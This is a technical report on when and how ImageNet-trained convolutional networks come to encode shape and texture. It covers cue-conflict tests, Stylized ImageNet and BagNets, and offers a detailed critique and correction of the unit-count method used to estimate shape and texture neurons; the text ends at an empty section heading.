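# When image classifiers come to encode shape and texture during training

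## Shape, texture and what it means for a network to have learned them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "tabby cat" or "oven", from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this research are convolutional neural networks, and most were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. A photograph of a cat holds at least two kinds of evidence for its label. Shape is the outline of the animal and the way its parts fit together, and texture is, in this case, the look of its fur. Either might be enough on its own, and since about 2018 researchers have argued over which of them trained networks use. A smaller number of studies, most of them from 2017 to 2021, examine when during training networks come to encode each one.

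### From pixels to a label

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet-50, the network used in many of these experiments, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The network takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels as input. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its own weights and adds up the results, so a filter whose weights suit a vertical edge gives a large number wherever there is one. Each later layer does the same to the output of the one before, so higher layers respond to combinations of simpler patterns and to wider patches of the original image. A number's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect it.

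ResNet-50 has five successive stages of layers. Stage 1 turns the image into a grid of 112 × 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. By the end of stage 5, the grid is 7 × 7, with 2,048 numbers at each position. A latent representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an image at some layer before its final answer. Each number in the list is a unit, also called a neuron, channel or dimension in papers. After stage 5, ResNet-50 averages each of the 2,048 units over the 49 positions. A final layer, the classifier, computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of those averages, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

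The averaging keeps how strongly a pattern was present but discards where it was. This matters for shape because the arrangement of an object's parts can then affect the answer only if some unit responds to that arrangement before the averaging.

### Epochs, checkpoints and learning-rate drops

The weights start out random. Training runs a batch of labelled images through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are with a number called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

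$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla l(x, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, $B$ for the batch of $n$ images, $\nabla l$ for the gradient of the loss on one image, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical recipe for ResNet-50. It trains for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, or about 5,000 updates per epoch, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 80. Over five runs, the trained network's top prediction was wrong on 23.6% of the validation images, which are not used in training, and the runs differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

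Learning-rate drops tend to show up in any training curve, because smaller steps let the weights settle. If the learning rate drops at epoch 30, a jump in some measure of shape just afterward is therefore weak evidence of a change specific to shape.

Researchers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and run their tests on each copy afterwards. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) used 18 checkpoints spread evenly between epochs 0 and 90, or about one every five epochs, which is roughly every 25,000 updates. Checkpoints this far apart can't distinguish a feature that appears after 500 updates from one that appears after 20,000.

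### The older view, and a network that ignores arrangement

Through most of the 2010s, researchers usually described these networks as a hierarchy in which early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and deep layers recognise the car. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in 2015 that later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts". In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis and collected the evidence for it. Visualisations of deep units often highlighted object parts. Jonas Kubilius and colleagues concluded in 2016, after many comparisons with people, that the networks learn human-like shape representations without being instructed to. Samuel Ritter and colleagues found in 2017 that networks grouped objects by shape rather than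 colour, as children do, although another group disputed this.

None of that shows that a network needs the arrangement of the parts to classify images. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that cannot use it. BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the 3 × 3 filters are replaced with 1 × 1 filters, so that each unit's receptive field is at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, depending on the version. The network scores each patch for every class and then averages the scores, so shuffling the patches would not change the result. In the paper's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

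Even with patches of 17 pixels, the BagNet matched AlexNet, a well-known full-image network from 2012. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Ordinary networks are also partly insensitive to layout. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to destroy the overall form but keep local patterns, the accuracy of VGG-16, another standard network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder to recognize. They also found that distant parts of the image interact more in deeper networks than in VGG-16, so deeper networks resemble a BagNet less closely.

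### The cat with elephant skin

BagNets show that small patches are sufficient for ImageNet, but not what an ordinary network does when given the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The best-known one is a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability, and labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability.

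The images come from style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the surface appearance of another. It grew out of work by Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge, who showed in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) that a Gram matrix can describe a texture. For each pair of units in a layer, the matrix records how strongly the two respond together, summed over all positions in the image, so it captures which patterns occur together but not where. Style transfer adjusts the pixels of a picture until its Gram matrices match those of the texture source, while keeping the network's deep-layer responses close to those the shape source produces.

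Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that no network would favour one cue simply because it could not recognise the other. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category. Of the human answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A separate group of people who were told to go by texture still leaned substantially towards shape.

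This percentage is the shape bias. If $n_s$ is the number of images for which the output is the shape class and $n_t$ the number for which it is the texture class,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither class, and there can be many of them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore also report shape match and texture match, the shares of *all* cue-conflict images that get the shape label or the texture label. Their standard ResNet-50 had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but about 40% of the images got neither label. This matters when following a network through training, because shape bias can rise without any change in shape match if texture match falls. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On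 the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same point with two hypothetical networks that have the same shape bias, one with a shape match of 8% and a texture match of 2%, the other with 80% and 20%. They also object that many of the images are hard to recognise.

### Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture was built into the network or came from the photographs it was trained on. They made a version of ImageNet in which texture doesn't help predict the label. They repainted each image once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a set of 79,434, and kept the original label. One lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape, and the next that of a portrait.

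Matching Gram matrices pixel by pixel is far too slow for more than a million images. The group used a faster method, AdaIN, from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. The early layers of a trained network first convert both the photograph $x$ and the painting $y$ into grids of units. For each unit, AdaIN then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions and gives the photograph the painting's values:

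$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

A second network, the decoder, turns the result back into an image. Suppose one unit responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. If the painting is full of such strokes, that unit's average in AdaIN's output will be high, but its peaks and troughs will be in the same places as for the photograph. The final image therefore keeps the photograph's layout but has a different surface. Using AdaIN for Stylized ImageNet and the older method for the cue-conflict images had a second advantage, since a network trained on Stylized ImageNet could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by getting used to the quirks of one stylising program.

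The accuracies below come from Geirhos and colleagues. They are top-5 accuracies, meaning the share of validation images for which the correct class was among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing would give 0.5%.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Trained and tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
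| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

Geirhos and colleagues take the BagNets' sharp drop in accuracy as a sign that stylising removes local texture cues and forces a network to combine information across long distances. That looks right for the smallest patches. But accuracy with 33-pixel patches is 48.9%, far above chance, so a good deal of local evidence must survive stylising, most likely fragments of contour.

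Training on Stylized ImageNet raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%, so the same architecture can favour either shape or texture, depending largely on the data. The group started its stylised training from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because that gave better results. This limits what the network can show about the order of learning, since it had learned from photographs first. Islam and colleagues trained both networks from scratch for their checkpoints, which makes the two training histories comparable.

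### What counts as shape, and what as texture

Researchers define shape and texture in different ways, which explains some of their disagreements. Geirhos and colleagues define an object's silhouette as its bounding contour in two dimensions. They use shape more broadly, for all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. They define texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that any part of it looks statistically like any other part. A picture crammed with bottles therefore counts as a texture, although a single bottle does not.

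Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's two-dimensional silhouette, meaning the set of pixels that belong to the object, regardless of its class. They acknowledge that this differs from the definition used by Geirhos and colleagues.

In a side view of a car, the circle where a wheel meets the bodywork counts as shape under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because it is an inner contour that helps describe the car's form. A silhouette loses nearly all of this circle and shows only the bottom of the tyre, where it sticks out below the car. Making a silhouette also takes some knowledge of objects. When Geirhos and colleagues turned photographs into black cut-outs, they had to check each one by hand, because the inside of a car wheel should be filled in but the hole of a doughnut should not.

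A zebra's stripes are harder to classify as shape or texture. They are texture in that one patch of flank looks much like the next. But they also bend around the belly and narrow down the legs, so they reveal the animal's three-dimensional form, as shape contours do in Geirhos and colleagues' definition. Under the silhouette definition, the stripes are not shape. But a zebra's outline is close to a horse's, so a network could recover the outline perfectly and still be unable to identify the animal.

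Newer definitions again separate shape from texture differently. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, split shape into global shape (the outline) and local shape (the parts). Under their definition, a wheel is local shape, and stripes are texture because they form a repetitive pattern. Kim and colleagues require texture to repeat within patches of various sizes and shape not to repeat. Read literally, their definition counts the two wheels of a car seen from the side as neither shape nor texture, because the wheels repeat but are too few to fill a patch. Hermann and colleagues define texture more broadly, including natural surfaces, small units repeated across space, and even image noise.

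A 33-pixel BagNet patch can hold a small wheel, or the beak that BagNets use to recognise flamingos. Brendel and Bethge showed that local evidence is enough for classification, but that evidence includes small shapes as well as texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape, and part of their disagreement with the texture-bias claim is about whether small features such as beaks count as shape or texture.

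### Three meanings of "learned"

Even with a fixed definition of shape, "the network has learned shape" can mean three different things.

- **Shape is recoverable.** A small model trained on the frozen network's latent representation, called a read-out, can work out the object's shape.
- **Shape takes up a large share of the representation.** Many of the units respond to it. The unit count, an estimate from correlations between paired images, measures this.
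- **Shape decides the answer.** When the cues conflict, the output follows the shape. Shape bias and shape match measure this.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose three small networks, each with ten units, only have to tell cats from elephants. An outline unit has the value +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's. A skin unit has the value +1 for fur and −1 for elephant hide. The final layer multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". The last two columns show what happens with the elephant-skinned cat.

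| Network | Outline units | Skin units | Weight per outline unit | Weight per skin unit | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 9 = −8 | elephant |
| B | 1 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 20 − 9 = 11 | cat |
| C | 9 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 9 − 20 = −11 | elephant |

A read-out can recover the outline perfectly from all three networks by copying a single outline unit. When outline and skin conflict, C classifies by skin even though the outline fills nine tenths of its representation, while B classifies by outline even though it fills only one tenth. On ordinary photographs, where outline and skin agree, all three networks are always right, so their accuracy doesn't show how they differ.

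Real networks show similar gaps, encoding shape information that mostly does not determine their answers. Hermann and colleagues trained simple read-outs on frozen ImageNet networks to name either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images, choosing among 16 classes (chance is 6.25%). Read-outs from AlexNet's convolutional layers identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%, although the network's own answers followed texture more often than shape. Read-outs from ResNet-50 just before its averaging step identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%, and shape accuracy was lower after averaging.

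A network can also classify an image by part of its shape without encoding the whole silhouette. If B had a unit that responded only to pointed ears instead of its outline unit, the ears would decide its answer, but no read-out could draw the rest of the animal from that unit. In a real case reported by Islam and colleagues, a network trained on Stylized ImageNet correctly labelled a stylised image "bird", but their read-out could extract only part of the bird's outline.

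"Decides the answer" is ambiguous in another way. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a network does not necessarily depend on the cue that wins in a conflict when it classifies ordinary pictures. Network A follows skin when the cues conflict. But if we set its nine skin units to zero on a normal photograph of a cat, the total is still +1, so the answer is still "cat".

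Recoverability also needs a baseline, because some information about outlines passes through a network whose weights are still random. Only what a read-out recovers beyond that baseline counts as learned.

A and B have the same units and differ only in one weight of the final layer, so a unit count or a read-out would give identical results for both. Similarly, in a real training run, shape could become recoverable at an early checkpoint but start to decide the network's answers only much later, or never.

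## Estimating how many units respond to shape and to texture

Just before its final layer, a ResNet-50 represents an image as 2,048 numbers, and training doesn't label any of them as shape or texture. The unit count is an attempt to estimate how many encode each. Islam and colleagues used it on finished networks and on their 18 checkpoints, so much of the direct evidence on when networks encode shape depends on this estimate.

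The method comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020). In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, they built a network that translates another network's latent representation into blocks of numbers, one block per human concept, and back again without loss. They had to choose the size of each block before training, so they devised a quick way to estimate it. They reasoned that a concept the original network captures needs a bigger block than one it ignores. The sizes describe the translated representation; in the original, they argued, a concept is spread over many units, and no single unit has a meaning of its own. Islam and colleagues used this estimate and interpreted the sizes as numbers of neurons that encode shape or texture.

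### Pairs of images that share one thing

If a unit encodes shape, it should respond similarly to two images with the same shape, even if they differ in other ways.

To get such images, Islam and colleagues started from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs from 20 classes with objects marked pixel by pixel by annotators. They kept the photographs with a single object, picked five textures at random from a collection of photographed surfaces, and used AdaIN to repaint each photograph once in each texture. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023) reused the set in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* and reported that it has 21,845 images, which means 4,369 photographs in five versions each.

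A shape pair is one photograph in two different textures, say a dog in cracked mud and the same dog in woven cloth. A texture pair is two photographs from different classes in the same texture, such as a dog and a bus both in cracked mud. The network processes both images of a pair. For each unit this gives two values, $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$, and over many pairs the two values have a correlation:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{mean of } (z_i^a-\mu_i^a)(z_i^b-\mu_i^b)}{\sigma_i^a\,\sigma_i^b}$$

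Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each value over the pairs, and the numerator is the covariance. Each unit has one correlation for shape pairs and another for texture pairs. If $\rho_i$ is close to 1 for shape pairs, changing the texture of a photograph hardly changes the unit's value.

Besides a silhouette, however, the two images in a shape pair share the same background layout, object size, inner contours and class. A unit that responded to a horizon line behind the dog would therefore count as a shape unit. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the general problem in a follow-up, *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information*, noting that the measure picks up both shape and colour if the images of a pair share both. So although the group defines shape as the silhouette, the unit count measures dependence on whatever in the photograph survives repainting.

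### The link to mutual information

Islam and colleagues justify the use of correlation by appeal to mutual information, which measures how much one value tells about another. It is zero if the two are independent. For the values of one unit across pairs,

$$\text{MI}(z_i^a, z_i^b) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho_i^2).$$

A correlation of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.21 bits of shared information, and a correlation of 0.9 guarantees at least 1.2 bits. This holds only if the unit's values follow a Gaussian distribution.

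The bound can fail when the values are not Gaussian. Foster and Grassberger (2010) wrote *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* to correct an earlier claim that it holds for any distribution. In their counterexample, almost all pairs of values lie at a single point and a rare few lie in a cluster elsewhere, so the correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the mutual information stays near zero. They thought this unlikely in real data except through outliers. But ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero inside each stage, so a unit that responds to only a few kinds of image will have many values near zero and a few large ones, a distribution that is not close to Gaussian. They also derived a bound that avoids the Gaussian assumption by replacing each value with its rank, but the unit count uses the plain correlation.

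The bound only motivates the method, because the counts are computed from $\rho$ itself. This matters for negative correlations, which are common with these image pairs. The bound depends on $\rho^2$, so a correlation of −0.25 counts as a little information, but in the unit count it is subtracted from the positive correlations of other units.

### Turning correlations into counts

The last step converts the two sets of correlations into numbers of units. A third factor, the residual, stands for everything other than shape and texture. Esser and colleagues give it the highest score any factor could reach, so that if the network captured shape and texture perfectly, each of the three factors would get a third of the units. A softmax over the three scores then divides the layer's $N$ units among the factors.

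The published formula can't have produced the published numbers. Esser and colleagues define a concept's score as the *sum* of the correlations over all units and give the residual a score of $N$, and Islam and colleagues describe the same method. Suppose the average texture correlation were 0.99, near the maximum. In a layer of 2,048 units, texture would score about 2,028 and the residual 2,048. Because a softmax compares exponentials, the residual's share would be almost 800 million times as large as texture's, and texture would get no units.

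Oliveira and colleagues state a version that works. They use the mean correlation instead of the sum, and fix the residual's score at 1:

$$N_k = N\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_{\text{shape}}}+e^{s_{\text{texture}}}+e^{1}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i^{k}$$

The code that Esser and Rombach (2020) released with the original paper does nearly the same thing. It adds up the covariances of all units, divides the total by the sum of their variances, and sets the residual to 1. The result is on the same scale as a mean correlation but gives more weight to units whose values vary more.

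Later papers repeat the error. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to video and prints the sum again, this time with a baseline of 1. Read literally, that formula would assign almost no units to the baseline. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) restates the original method, including the sum. The reported counts in these papers look sensible, so the error is very probably in the write-ups and not in the programs, and anyone reimplementing the method from the text would notice it quickly.

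### Counts in finished networks

Islam and colleagues report these counts for the last stage of each network, out of 2,048 units.

| Network | Trained on | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50 | both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 365 | 667 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 371 | 661 |
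| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | ImageNet | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ImageNet | 276 | 841 |

The models rank in the order expected of a measure of shape. Training on Stylized ImageNet raises the shape count and lowers the texture count. The BagNets have the fewest shape units, and the count falls slightly as their patches get smaller. The deeper ResNets have slightly more shape units. Most of the gain from Stylized ImageNet disappears when a network trained on both datasets is then fine-tuned on photographs. In the 2022 follow-up, shape accounted for 23.7% of this network's units before fine-tuning and 18.4% after.

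The differences between models are surprisingly small. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches can hardly represent the outline of a bus, yet it has 276 shape units, about four fifths as many as an ordinary ResNet-50.

Islam and colleagues also applied the method to each stage. The stages differ in width, so they give percentages.

| ResNet-50 stage | ImageNet: shape | ImageNet: texture | Stylized: shape | Stylized: texture |
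|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

The two networks are nearly identical up to stage 3 and differ mainly in stage 5. Islam and colleagues conclude that a bias towards shape changes mostly the last two stages. However, the networks in the tables are not the ones trained from scratch for the checkpoints. If the stylised one is the network of Geirhos and colleagues, which started from ImageNet weights, its early stages may have changed little from those weights, which would explain part of the pattern.

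The high texture figures in the early stages are also partly due to how the images were made. AdaIN sets the average response of each early unit in a helper network to the value it has for the texture. The early units of ResNet-50 respond to similarly simple patterns, and the estimation method averages each unit's response over all positions. Those averages will therefore follow the texture almost regardless of what ResNet-50 has learned.

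The pattern is different in AlexNet. When the network is trained on ImageNet, shape rises from 17.0% in the first convolutional layer to 21.7% after the last pooling layer, while texture falls from 35.0% to 23.8%. These trends reverse in the fully connected layers that follow, which combine all positions. The last one before the classifier has 18.0% shape and 30.6% texture. When the network is trained on Stylized ImageNet, shape exceeds texture from the third convolutional layer on and ends at 26.0%, compared with 21.5% for texture.

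An appendix table in Islam and colleagues' paper, which compares ResNet-50, AlexNet and VGG-16, has errors in two rows. It gives the ImageNet ResNet-50 as 14.1% shape and 40.2% texture, but those are the stage 2 figures. The final-stage figures are 17.0% and 33.8%, as Islam and colleagues' conference slides and the 2022 follow-up confirm. The ResNet-50 row therefore compares stage 2 of the ImageNet network with the final stage of the Stylized ImageNet one, so stylised training appears to lower the texture share by 16.9 percentage points, when the fall at the final stage is 10.5. The VGG-16 row has a similar error. Its 15.3% and 37.9% are identical to the ResNet-50 figures for stage 4, whereas the text beside the table gives 710 shape units and 1,321 texture units for VGG-16, about 17% and 32% of the 4,096 in that layer.

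### What the counts imply about the correlations

None of these papers reports the mean correlations behind its counts, but inverting the softmax recovers them. The calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report. They assume that Islam and colleagues used the workable formula or the nearly equivalent code.

Start with a layer in which both mean correlations are zero. The formula still gives shape a share of

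$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^0+e^1} = \frac{1}{4.718} = 21.2\%,$$

or 434 of 2,048 units, and texture the same. So a layer with no sign of either factor would have more "shape units" than the ImageNet ResNet-50, which has 349.

The effect appears in Esser and colleagues' own test, which used coloured handwritten digits and a classifier trained to name the digit whatever its colour. Of the classifier's 64 units, the method assigned 22 to the digit and 11 to colour. It would have assigned 13 to colour if the correlation were zero, so the 11 colour units are no evidence that the classifier encodes colour. For an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it, the method assigned 12 units to the digit and 19 to colour. These counts are informative only as a comparison between the two networks.

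To recover a mean correlation, divide a factor's count by the residual's, take the logarithm and add 1. The ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 − 349 − 692 = 1,007 residual units, so

$$s_{\text{shape}} = 1+\ln\frac{349}{1007} = -0.06, \qquad s_{\text{texture}} = 1+\ln\frac{692}{1007} = 0.62.$$

On average, two versions of the same photograph produced very slightly opposite responses. That would be an odd way for a classifier to respond to content, and the result comes from how the pairs are made.

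A shape pair always has two different textures, and there are only five. Take a unit that ignores the photograph entirely and has the value 1 for cracked mud and 0 for the other four textures. Its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.16. In a shape pair at most one image is in cracked mud, so the product of the two values is always 0, and the covariance is 0 − 0.2² = −0.04. The correlation is −0.04/0.16 = −0.25. The same holds for any unit that responds only to texture, because knowing that one image has a high-valued texture means that the other must have one of the remaining four. Texture therefore lowers the shape score by a quarter of the texture score, and adding that quarter back gives a corrected value:

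$$s_{\text{shape}}^{\text{corrected}} = s_{\text{shape}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,s_{\text{texture}}$$

Almost no such effect occurs in the other direction, because texture pairs draw on thousands of photographs. Excluding same-class pairs lowers the texture score slightly, by about a nineteenth of the part of the response that depends on class.

| Network | Shape score | Texture score | Shape, corrected |
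|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | −0.20 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

These numbers make much more sense. The BagNet with the smallest patches has practically no shape signal, compared with 276 shape units under the counting method. Stylised training makes the shape signal about four times as large as in the ordinary ResNet-50, while the counts rose by only about half. In the ImageNet network, texture outweighs shape by about six to one, up from two to one in the counts.

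For a layer that responds to texture alone, the formula gives shape 12.5%, the lowest share possible with these pairs. Islam and colleagues report exactly this share for stage 1 and describe it as a moderate share of shape-encoding neurons in an early layer, but it is not evidence that the layer has any. (Stage 1 has only 64 units, so the reported 12.5% is eight units after rounding.) In the later stages, the corrected score of the ImageNet network rises slowly to about 0.04, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10, and that of the Stylized ImageNet network rises to about 0.05, 0.09, 0.18 and 0.40. The correction makes it clearer that stylised training acts mainly on the last two stages.

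For AlexNet, the floor matters more than the correction. After the last pooling layer, the estimates are 21.7% for shape and 23.8% for texture, both close to the floor of 21.2% that zero correlation gives. The implied scores are only 0.08 and 0.17, so the estimates are similar because neither factor predicts the layer's units well.

### How far to trust the correction

The correction assumes that the effects of shape and texture on a unit add up, and that any effect of their particular combination behaves like noise, unrelated from one texture to the next. Real units only partly fit these assumptions. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, and only the photograph and the texture vary in this image set. If the two effects simply added, they would account for all of a unit's variation, and the corrected shape score and the texture score would sum to 1. They sum to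 0.72 for the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 0.62 for the Stylized ImageNet version. The remaining variation must come from combinations of shape and texture, as when a unit responds to a dog's outline in one texture but not in another.

One can avoid the assumption by measuring a slightly different quantity, the share of the total variation that lies between photographs after averaging each photograph's responses over its five textures. With five versions per photograph, that share is exactly $(1+4s_{\text{shape}})/5$. It is 0.15 for the ImageNet ResNet-50, 0.47 for the Stylized ImageNet version and 0.03 for the BagNet with 9-pixel patches. The values are somewhat higher, because averaging over only five textures leaves in some of the combination effects, but the networks are in the same order.

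This also changes the meaning of the residual, which Islam and colleagues suggest covers other properties such as colour and lighting. The colour and lighting of a repainted image come from the photograph or the texture, so they are already part of one factor or the other. The residual's score is always 1, so it gets roughly half the units in every network.

Islam and colleagues say that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline score, and that the counts are meant for comparing networks. They also argue that any biases in the estimate will cancel out when shape is compared with texture. This argument fails here, because using five textures lowers the shape score but doesn't change the texture score.

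Comparisons between networks can also go wrong, because a change in the response to texture changes the shape count. Islam and colleagues tested a self-attention network, which replaces convolutions with layers that weigh positions against each other. It had 384 shape units, 35 more than ResNet-50, and 610 texture units. Its corrected shape score is 0.10, the same as ResNet-50's, so the extra shape units come almost entirely from a weaker response to texture. Similarly, if the texture score of the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 0.62 to 0.30 while its corrected shape score stayed fixed, its shape count would rise from 349 to about 411. When the shape count rises over training while the texture count falls, some or all of the rise may therefore come from a weaker response to texture.

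The counts are therefore relative scores on a compressed scale. The method averages over all units before producing a count, without deciding whether any individual unit encodes shape, so a statement like "349 neurons encode shape" does not refer to 349 identifiable neurons. The same mean could come from a few units that depend strongly on shape or from many that depend on it weakly.

Units can be counted directly. Kowal and colleagues, working on video, counted a unit as encoding a factor only if its correlation for that factor exceeded 0.5, so a unit could encode both factors or neither. Their factors were static information, which is visible in a single frame, and dynamic information, which needs several frames. For one network trained on the Kinetics-400 collection of action videos, the softmax method assigned 21.4% of the units to dynamic information. In the direct count, some units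 encoded static information alone and others encoded both, but none encoded dynamic information alone. For shape and texture, Islam and colleagues ranked individual units by their correlations to remove or keep the top ones, but their published counts all come from the softmax.

### Do the counts track behaviour?

Even a relative score is useful if it correlates with how networks behave, but the evidence from single networks is mixed. *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information* trained ResNet-50 on stylised images with an extra reward for high correlation across shape pairs, which is close to training it on the test. The shape count rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, the texture count fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and the corrected shape score rose from 0.40 to about 0.73. Shape bias rose only from 79.8% to 83.1%, so the network's answers hardly changed even though a much larger part of its representation now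 depended on the content of the photograph.

The relation between unit counts and shape bias is clearer across many networks. Oliveira and colleagues measured 624 networks that had finished training on ImageNet, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with self-attention. For the layer before the classifier, they calculated shape units as a share of shape and texture units together, and compared this share with shape bias on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. The share ranged from about 35% to 55%. Its correlation with shape bias was 0.66, so one measure accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. Both also correlated with ImageNet accuracy, at 0.57 for the share of shape units and 0.45 for shape bias.

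The result is encouraging because the two measures use different images and different parts of the network. But the residual drops out of the ratio, which then depends only on the difference between the shape and texture scores. A network can get a high ratio by responding more to shape or less to texture, and it is unclear from the 0.66 which of the two goes with shape bias. The 624 networks are also far from independent, since 89 are ResNets and 42 belong to a single family of transformers. The strength of the relations varied a good deal between families.

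Oliveira and colleagues also found that networks with higher shape counts tended to have lower texture counts. Across the same networks, the shape count ranged from about 18% to 27% and the texture count from about 21% to 32%, with a correlation of −0.91 and a slope of roughly −1. The residual stayed between 50% and 55%. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of feature compete, and that better networks replace texture units with shape units.

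Much of that pattern would appear without any competition, because the softmax divides a fixed total, so whatever raises one share lowers the others. If the corrected shape scores and the texture scores varied independently and equally widely across networks, the softmax alone would produce a correlation of about −0.6 between the counts near the middle of the reported ranges. The texture effect in the shape pairs would strengthen this to about −0.7. The ends of the reported ranges suggest that texture scores vary about twice as widely as shape scores, in which case the correlation would be about −0.85 even if the two still varied independently.

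The steady residual is no more informative, because the formula keeps it between 42% and 58% for any network whose corrected shape score and texture score are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. A real trade-off may still explain the change from −0.85 to −0.91, and the slope is somewhat steeper than the formula alone would produce. Reporting the mean correlations before the softmax would show how large any such trade-off is.

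## How the unit counts change over training on natural and stylised images

Islam and colleagues (2021) trained two ResNet-50s from random weights, one on ImageNet and one on Stylized ImageNet, and computed the unit count at each of the 18 checkpoints. Early in training, texture dominated stage 5 of both networks. The texture count then fell and the shape count rose, and the shape count rose further and faster on stylised images. In stage 4 of the ImageNet network, the shape count rose only marginally. Islam and colleagues concluded that the deepest stage encodes a large proportion of the shape information.

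### How far the curves can move

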